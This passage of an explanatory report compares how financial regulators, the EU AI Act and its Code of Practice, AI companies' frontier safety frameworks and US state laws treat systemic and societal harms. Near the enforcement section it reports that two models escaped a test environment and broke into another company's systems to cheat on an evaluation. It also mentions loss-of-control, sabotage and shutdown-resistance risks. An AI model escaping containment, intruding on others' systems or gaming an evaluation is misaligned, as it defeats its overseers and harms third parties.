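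A regulator responsible for all five banks might do the opposite. If it cut the required ratio from 10% to 9% after the loan losses, every bank would comply and none would have to sell. The regulator would be relaxing a safety rule just when each bank looked weaker, which makes sense only for the system as a whole.

### Supervising the system

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain gave separate bodies the jobs of supervising individual firms and monitoring risks to the whole financial system. Under a 2012 law, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England looks for risks to the system as a whole but does not supervise any bank itself.

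The FPC sets the countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. It can order the other two regulators to act on certain matters, such as limits on banks' total borrowing. It can also make recommendations more widely, and the two regulators must either follow them or explain publicly why not. In 2014 it recommended that each lender limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of its new mortgages. A single loan of that size may be sensible, but the FPC was worried about the effect on spending and house prices if a great many households had one.

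The American equivalent, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, is weaker. Congress created it in 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its voting members head existing regulators. It mainly shares information and recommends action to others. Its strongest power is to put a large financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It has done this to four companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble and had ignored the cost of the extra regulation. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. The judge's demands were reasonable for a company facing heavy costs, but they moved the council back towards judging one firm at a time.

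The evidence on whether system-wide powers work is moderately encouraging. Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven compared 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and found that lending grew more slowly where governments used these powers. The relationship was weaker in richer and more open economies, where borrowers can more easily turn to foreign lenders. Governments also tend to tighten the rules during lending booms, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

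Spain provides clearer evidence, because from 2000 its banks had to set money aside in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found that when the crisis came, firms borrowing from banks with larger reserves got more credit and kept more of their workers. The reserves softened the crisis but did not prevent it, and Spain still needed European money to rescue its banks in 2012.

Britain has had one apparent success and one clear failure. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the FPC cut the countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero, and banks kept lending. But the government was guaranteeing loans at the same time, so nobody can say how much the cut contributed. In September 2022 the price of British government bonds dropped sharply. Pension funds that had used borrowed money to invest in those bonds had to sell them, which pushed the price down further, much as with the five banks.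 The spiral stopped only after the Bank of England began buying the bonds. The FPC had looked at this risk in 2018, but many of the funds were based abroad and none was a bank, so its usual tools did not apply to them.

### What financial regulators have said about AI

In an April 2025 report on AI, the FPC raised concerns that banks might rely on flawed models for important decisions such as lending, that many firms might depend on the same few AI suppliers, and that AI could help cyberattackers. It also warned that, much as in the asset-sale example, many trading firms using similar models might take similar positions and then sell the same assets at the same time. A trading model might also learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely.

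These were mostly warnings about what could happen. An earlier survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had found that 75% of firms already used AI, but very few of the uses were fully autonomous. In October 2025 the FPC also warned that the share prices of technology companies focused on AI looked stretched and could fall sharply. That risk comes from investors' enthusiasm for AI and would exist even if the models worked perfectly.

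The US council has shifted its emphasis towards the benefits of AI. Its 2023 annual report was the first to list AI as a vulnerability in the financial system. In December 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a working group that would look for ways AI could make the system more resilient and also monitor the risks.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British members of parliament, criticised the country's financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and called for stress tests built around AI failures. It also noted that the government had not yet used its power to put critical technology suppliers under the financial regulators' oversight. That power matters because a bank's supervisor can tell the bank how to use a model but has little control over the company that made it.

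All these statements are about threats to finance. Job losses from AI would concern the FPC mainly if people who lost their jobs stopped repaying their loans. A body can therefore monitor a whole system and still leave out most kinds of societal harm.

### How far the comparisons with AI hold

Other people decide how to use a general-purpose model, as they do with the Utah railway. Under Kavanaugh's test, a recruitment tool that another company built on the model would be a separate project, and a reviewer of the model could ignore it. Sotomayor's test might give a different answer, because an AI developer, unlike a railway, can turn customers away and restrict what they do. A reviewer with the power to set conditions on the model could therefore prevent some of the later harm.

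In the United States, releasing an AI model does not usually trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), because the act applies to federal decisions and a company does not generally need federal approval to release a model. A data centre may need a permit, but an environmental review would cover the centre's effects on things like water and air, not the effects of its models on the labour market.

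Banking is a closer comparison for failures that models share, because employers who use the same hiring algorithm are in much the same position as banks that hold the same bond. Researchers can also measure these failures, but Bommasani and colleagues needed one company's private records to do so, whereas a bank supervisor can demand such records from every bank.

Harms other than shared failures are much harder to measure. Pollution is measured in kilograms and capital in dollars, so a reviewer can add up the figures for several mines or banks and compare the total with a limit. Damage to public knowledge or democratic control has no such unit, and there is no agreed level at which it becomes unacceptable. The EU AI Act took the term "systemic risk" from finance, but it has no equivalent of a capital ratio for these harms. Even in banking, regulators developed their measures over decades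 of crises, and those measures still did not cover the pension funds.

Legal powers differ just as much. A bank needs a licence, and its regulators can order it to raise capital or stop a line of business. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined AI rules in 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The paper does not cover the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

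Schwab and colleagues also found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. They note that an earlier comparison of California's law on advanced models with the EU AI Act found the same gap. A regulator might therefore never learn of a fault that did slight harm in each of a thousand products, although the total harm could be serious. The 1978 definition of cumulative impact required US agencies to look for this sort of total.

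## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, protect the people a company or public authority uses it on, much as device law protects patients. Its rules on the most capable general-purpose models also cover harm to society as a whole.

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. In the hiring case, pymetrics would be the provider and each employer would be a deployer.

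### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth, which starts in December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

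Most of these bans protect a person from a particular kind of treatment. The digital rights group CDT (2025) gives the example of an employer using biometric data to work out whether a worker belongs to a trade union. Some bans also protect things that people share, as the ban on scraping faces does by keeping everyone a little more anonymous in public. Lawmakers could protect that anonymity without showing which company had harmed whom, but a ban only makes sense for a practice they are willing to give up entirely.

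High-risk uses, the tier below banned ones, are legal under certain conditions. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first applies to products that older product-safety law already requires an outside body to check before sale. AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, as it might be in a surgical robot. The second is through a list of uses in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring.

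A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment and register the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

As with medical devices, much depends on how the company describes its product. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the intended purpose that the provider specifies. The provider then has to manage risks throughout the system's life. Fry describes this as identifying risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and estimating how likely they are, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that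 the system meets the Act's requirements.

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, the definition of foreseeable misuse in *Article 3* mentions interaction with other AI systems. The definition probably doesn't cover applicants whom several employers' systems reject for the same reason, because employers who each follow the provider's instructions are not misusing anything.

The same article defines the "serious incidents" that can happen after a system goes on sale. They include deaths, breaches of fundamental rights law, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to the environment. The list covers harm to society as well as to individuals, since infrastructure and the environment are shared. But everything on it is an event, so a slow fall in employment or in the quality of public information would be hard to report as a serious incident.

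### How the Act applies to hiring tools

Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray. They are included because, according to *Recital 57* in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, they can affect people's careers and livelihoods and may perpetuate discrimination against women, older people, disabled people or ethnic minorities.

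The pymetrics games would clearly be high-risk, because they evaluate applicants by profiling them. The company would have to look for the kind of adverse impact that researchers later found in its records. The Act therefore addresses both individual and group harm in hiring, at least as written.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules on employment protect workers against unfair choices between them, but not against the loss of jobs. Suppose a company employs 100 people to answer customers' questions. If it buys software to rank applicants for those jobs, the software is high-risk. If it then dismisses 60 people because a chatbot can answer most of the questions, the job losses do not make the chatbot high-risk, even though it has affected far more livelihoods. But an AI system used to choose which 60 people to dismiss is high-risk, because Annex III also covers decisions to end someone's employment.

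The draft guidance in the European Commission's *Employment* follows the same logic. It classifies a system that assigns shifts according to workers' past behaviour as high-risk, because the system can reduce someone's pay. It excludes an AI travel planner that suggests flights and hotels, because the planner does not evaluate workers or decide on their careers or dismissal. The planner would presumably remain excluded even if it made the company's travel department unnecessary.

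There is a reasonable case for this boundary. A provider can test whether its software ranks equally qualified men and women differently, but it cannot know how many people each customer will employ. The law also doesn't normally treat labour-saving machinery as a violation of workers' rights. Some labour lawyers think the boundary is too narrow even for the treatment of workers. Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that a product-safety framework cannot adequately deal with the imbalance of power between employers and employees, and wants separate rules for workplace AI.

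### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must make their own assessment before they first use a high-risk system. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition, applies this requirement to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens job applicants with AI would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software would not, even if it rejected a hundred times as many people. *Recital 96*, in the same edition, justifies the choice by the public nature of services such as education, healthcare and housing.

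The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes how it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It identifies the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It explains how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority.

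The assessment under Article 27 is broader than the ordinary review of a US study or medical device, because the deployer must consider groups as well as individuals and must look at the actual setting. But Article 27 sets no standard that a system must meet. As with an American environmental impact statement, the organisation must study a harm but need not avoid it. Deployers may also rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's. If 50 hospitals adopted the same hiring tool and relied on one assessment, none would have to consider what happens to a nurse whom the tool rejects at all 50.

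### The definition of systemic risk

The Act's second set of rules applies to general-purpose models. All providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties, but only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks from the model. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and several phrases in the definition affect which harms count.

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but its list of definitions does not include harm. A clerk who loses her job because software does it more cheaply has been harmed in the everyday sense of the word, but may not have been under Smuha's definition of harm as a wrongful setback.

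Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider three readings of this phrase. Under the strictest reading, a type of risk counts only if less advanced models don't pose it at all. That would exclude almost everything, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. Under the loosest reading, the risk only has to come from something that advanced models can do, such as writing text. They would prefer the loosest reading, but they conclude that the law supports a middle one, under which the risk must be significantly greater with the most advanced models than with others.

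Suppose an old model and a new one would each lead employers to unfairly reject 5% of qualified applicants. With 10 million qualified applicants, either model would wrong 500,000 people, but the new model's bias would not be a systemic risk, because it is no worse than the old one's. If the new model raised the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, that would be a systemic risk, even though an epidemic would still be unlikely in any given year.

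Job losses fit this part of the definition better than discrimination does. A model that can do more of an accountant's work could displace more accountants, so the risk grows with capability.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health or "the society as a whole". If "market" means only commerce, a flood of false information that damaged democratic debate might not count. Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives that reading some support, since it begins with the aim of improving the internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights that EU law builds into it. Large job losses would satisfy either reading.

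The phrase "society as a whole" goes furthest beyond individual harm. The Act does not define it, but the other items on the list already cover injuries and violations of people's rights, so the phrase would be redundant if it meant only those. It could plausibly cover harm to the labour market, public knowledge and democratic control.

Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning it can pass from the model into the many products other companies build with it. This describes the spread of a single model's faults well, but is less suited to the harm that arises when different companies' models all make the same mistake. Hacker and colleagues point out that research on systemic risk in finance concentrates on such interactions, whereas the Act starts from the capabilities of one model.

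### The computing threshold

Testing every model against this definition would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by its training tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

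The amount of computation is easy to calculate but only a rough guide to danger. Hacker and colleagues observe that a small model inside critical infrastructure could be more dangerous than a huge one that few people use. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model may stop counting as one of the most advanced when better models appear, even though its users and risks have not changed.

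### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a provider should assess systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, and published it in July 2025 after feedback from companies, civil society and other experts. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a provider that follows the Code complies with the parts of the Act that the Code covers.

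The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. It begins with the five types of risk in the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to economic security, democratic processes, freedom of information and the environment, and risks from concentration of power. An IRB could not consider most of these, and the FDA would have no reason to. On paper, this is one of the broadest remits of any technology reviewer.

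The Code then specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- The model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- Humans could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model could enable the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

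For each of these, the provider defines tiers of risk based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might be the ability to help an amateur break into a small company, and the next the ability to break into a power company unaided.

For every other risk, the provider first decides whether it is systemic. It lists possible risks using the five types, considers factors such as how quickly each harm could spread and how hard it would be to reverse, and keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition. If capability tiers don't suit one of these risks, the provider can judge it by other criteria.

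A provider has much the same duties for any risk it has identified as systemic, whether or not the risk is one of the four. It writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. Independent evaluators normally test the model too. The provider may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must explain that judgment in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and continue to monitor the model after release.

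The provider's initial decision about which risks are systemic therefore matters a great deal. A company that took job losses seriously could study them with methods the Code suggests, such as market analyses, forecasts, surveys and expert interviews. Another company could reason that job losses depend on employers and leave them off its list. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send the AI Office, so the public may not learn which risks they considered and dismissed.

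### Systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues sorts risks by how the harm comes about: someone uses AI maliciously, the AI malfunctions, or its widespread deployment changes society and the economy. It calls only the last category systemic, so none of the Code's four specified systemic risks is systemic in the report.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice | *International AI Safety Report* |
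|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunction |
| Effects on the labour market | Systemic if the provider decides so | Systemic risk |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic if the provider decides so | Systemic risk |

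This is partly a difference of vocabulary, and the report did not have to define legal duties. But the difference can mislead a reader who assumes that a company with a full assessment of "systemic risk" must have considered unemployment.

The report also shows that a focus on the most advanced models can include the labour market. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept the effects on jobs.

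### Which risks a provider can test

During the drafting of the Code, people disagreed about whether it should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise and criticise it. Fundamental rights are among the Code's five types of risk, but discrimination and mass-produced false information are not among its four specified risks. Providers might therefore never assess these two problems, although both are already harming people. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. None of the four specified risks covers that harm, which the Act's ninth ban now addresses directly.

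In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who led its drafting asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

A defender of the Code could add that a legal duty should concern something a single provider can test and change. A company can measure whether its model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and can train it to refuse. It can also measure how many of an accountant's tasks the model does well, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs depends on employers, competing models and the demand for accounting. A provider can block help with weapons without making its model much less useful to anyone else, but it has no separate set of requests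 to block to prevent job losses, because the same spreadsheet might save one accountant an evening's work and lead another firm not to hire anyone.

This is a good reason not to make each provider responsible for total job losses, but a weaker reason to let providers ignore them, because each provider can at least report what its model can do and how customers use it. A labour ministry could combine these reports, much as a bank supervisor combines figures from several banks.

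The argument doesn't work for discrimination at all. A provider can test for it by giving its model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the ratings. Discrimination is easier to test for than loss of control, which is on the specified list. There may be two good reasons to leave discrimination off the list. Older models discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to frontier models, and other laws cover it. The second reason would be stronger if the Act's rules on hiring tools were already in force.

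Hacker and colleagues suggest that the Act could define systemic risk by the scale and nature of the harm and state openly, as a separate rule, that only certain companies have to assess it, such as those above a given size. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, and it does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced platforms. Under this approach, regulators could call a model's risk systemic even if the law placed no duty on its provider.

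### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the responsible unit had 36 people. The chairs of the Code had supported a staff of 100 for the office's AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole.

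The week before Stan's report, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. This is an argument for the Code's priorities. The incident involved two of the four specified risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a unit of 36 people that has to deal with such cases will probably have little time to ask companies about unemployment.

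On 24 August the office sent providers its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, who has represented such companies, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show what the office expects of providers. They should have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, prepared the required documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. If the office also asked which other risks a company had considered and why it had dismissed them, the optional part of the Code would matter more.

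The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other companies' models. These companies may be the first to notice a fault that appears in many products. In October the Commission published guidance on responsibility inside a provider. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This should make it harder for everyone in a company to assume someone else is dealing with a problem, but it does not settle who is responsible for an effect that several companies produce together.

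Lawmakers have postponed the rules on high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III, including hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Article 6* in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft in July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A job applicant rejected by an AI tool today can still use discrimination and data protection law, but the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the employer or the provider. The EU is therefore enforcing its newer and less familiar kind of review before the ordinary product rules.

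### Other jurisdictions

Few other governments regulate AI models themselves. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions for provisions in four areas: duties to assess systemic risk, ways of evaluating models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas and 11 in all four, but only five had more than one provision in every area.

The prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so a government with such rules usually can't act until someone misuses a model. About four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, so the duties they enforce tend to fall on businesses they already supervised, such as banks and online platforms, rather than on the developer. These bodies can protect a bank's customers from a faulty model, but they have little authority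 over effects across many industries.

Kenya and Nigeria may go further, as they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the survey. Outside the group, California has a law on advanced models, but it applies to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", terms with no direct equivalent in the EU rules.

European rules might also affect models elsewhere, but the researchers whom Schwab and colleagues cite disagree about how much. Some argue that other countries gain little, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. Others argue that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more convincing for the four specified risks, where a provider may have to retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests. An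 assessment of job losses would mostly produce documents, which a company could easily prepare for Europe alone.

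## Safety frameworks of AI companies and US frontier-AI rules

Several AI companies wrote safety policies for their most capable models before any law required them to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on these policies. The policies cover harm to people who never used the model, such as deaths in an epidemic that it helped someone engineer. But they mostly cover harm that is both very large and sudden, as do the American state laws.

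### How a frontier safety framework works

In a frontier safety framework, a company states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. For each category of risk, such as biological weapons, the threshold is a capability that would make the danger much greater. The company tests its models for that capability and adds safeguards if a model has it or the company can't rule it out. These safeguards usually include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

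Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

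Companies do reach the thresholds in their safety frameworks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. When OpenAI last rewrote its framework, in April 2025, it specified responses only for the lower level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis.

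The company itself makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's policy, found that the policy still relied on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks and aims to have independent experts review them. In them, it also explains whether it thinks a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. A company that counts all the benefits but only the catastrophic risks would repeat the imbalance in the Common Rule.

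### Which effects on society trigger an obligation

Anthropic's policy (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (last updated in April 2026) all set narrow thresholds.

| Company | Capabilities with thresholds | Closest to a gradual effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Research fast enough to upset the global balance of power |
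| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | None |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | Large changes in people's beliefs and behaviour |

None of the three frameworks has a separate threshold for job losses or damage to public knowledge. Only Anthropic's covers concentration of power, and it does so indirectly.

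Anthropic defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A collapse of the labour market or of democratic government might fit that description, but the company's obligations depend on its thresholds, which are much narrower. The threshold for automated research comes closest to covering such harms, but Anthropic currently applies it only to research on AI. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

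If a model could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff, the company would therefore have to guard it much more closely, but would not have to do anything about the jobs of those researchers or of people doing similar work elsewhere.

OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, and ruled out releasing a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

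The new framework's criteria probably explain the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion would not easily meet several of these conditions, because propaganda is old, it works gradually, and its victims are hard to count. A slow loss of trust in elections might qualify as irreversible, but it would still have to be measurable.

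Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, some of them with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study, which randomly assigned people to a chatbot or to a comparison group without AI and measured their attitudes before and after. Some of the chatbots had explicit instructions to steer people's views, which let the researchers compare how well a model manipulates with how readily it does so unprompted.

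Both companies seem to have been responding to the fact that persuasion is harder to measure than knowledge of pathogens. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, while Google DeepMind thought its research was good enough to try a threshold, which it still calls "exploratory". Even that threshold is about deliberate misuse, so a chatbot that left a billion people slightly worse informed, without anyone intending it, would not obviously reach it.

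The EU may have partly reversed OpenAI's decision, because the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that follow it to assess large-scale manipulation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Research that informs and thresholds that bind

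Companies also study effects that their frameworks leave out. Anthropic says its research on societal impacts and its rules for customers address concerns other than catastrophic risk. Several developers publish research on AI and jobs.

This research can inform governments and the public, but it doesn't commit the company to anything. A company that finds its chatbot has halved the demand for translators could, without breaking any promise, publish the finding and then release a version that translates better. If it finds that the chatbot can guide a student through making a nerve agent, its framework already calls for added safeguards before release. Rules for customers fall in between. A ban on political campaigning, for example, restricts what customers do with a model but doesn't affect whether the company should release it.

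Research can lead a company to set a threshold, as it did at Google DeepMind for manipulation. But thresholds may bind a company less than they seem to. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to take alone.

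Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The concern is an aggregate effect, much like that of the five banks selling the same bond. The argument is reasonable, though it also suits a company that wants to keep up with its competitors. In banking, the answer was a regulator with power over all the banks. Anthropic similarly thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

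### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California was the first state to require such frameworks by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

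The framework has to cover "catastrophic risk", which has three parts:

- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- It arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

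The model must also contribute materially to the harm. Property includes intangible things such as data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count.

Three invented cases with the same total loss show how much these conditions matter. In the second case, 4,000 firms each lose $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $1.2 billion.

| What happens | Total loss | Over $1 billion in a single incident? | One of the listed kinds of conduct? |
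|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone destroys one payment company's records | $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Models acting alone steal from 4,000 firms over three years | $1.2 billion | Probably not | Yes |
| Employers replace clerks with chatbots, and the clerks lose wages | $1.2 billion | No | No |

Only the first case clearly qualifies. In the second, each firm's yearly loss is one ten-thousandth of the amount required. The law does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that a campaign run by one model is a single incident, but that argument would be harder to make if different criminals used different models. The clerks' case does not qualify, because the chatbots did nothing on the list. Lost wages are also probably not damage to property. The first case might not qualify if a human hacker had directed the model at each step, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only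 conduct without meaningful human oversight.

The threshold for deaths and injuries works the same way. A product that seriously injures 100 people one at a time exceeds the number in the law but is not covered, because the injuries do not come from a single incident and an ordinary product fault is not on the list.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The governor insisted on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, but New York still gives large developers less time to report a critical safety incident, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. New York also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue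 of any company large enough to have to publish a framework.

New York's law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience of firms whose failures affect one another. But its rules would have to work within a law about catastrophic risk.

As of early December 2026, only California's law, which took effect in January 2026, is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that threatened lawsuits over state AI laws he considered too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Polk thought it unclear how federal policy would affect the RAISE Act.

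Requiring a company to comply with its published framework makes its promises legally enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both address their legal duties in documents separate from their own policies. A company could therefore add a threshold for job losses to its own policy without making that threshold enforceable by California's attorney general.

### The White House accord

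Neither state requires an outside audit. New York's bill originally did, and California's working group on AI policy had recommended audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, calls for such audits. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX has since agreed to the deadlines on xAI's behalf.

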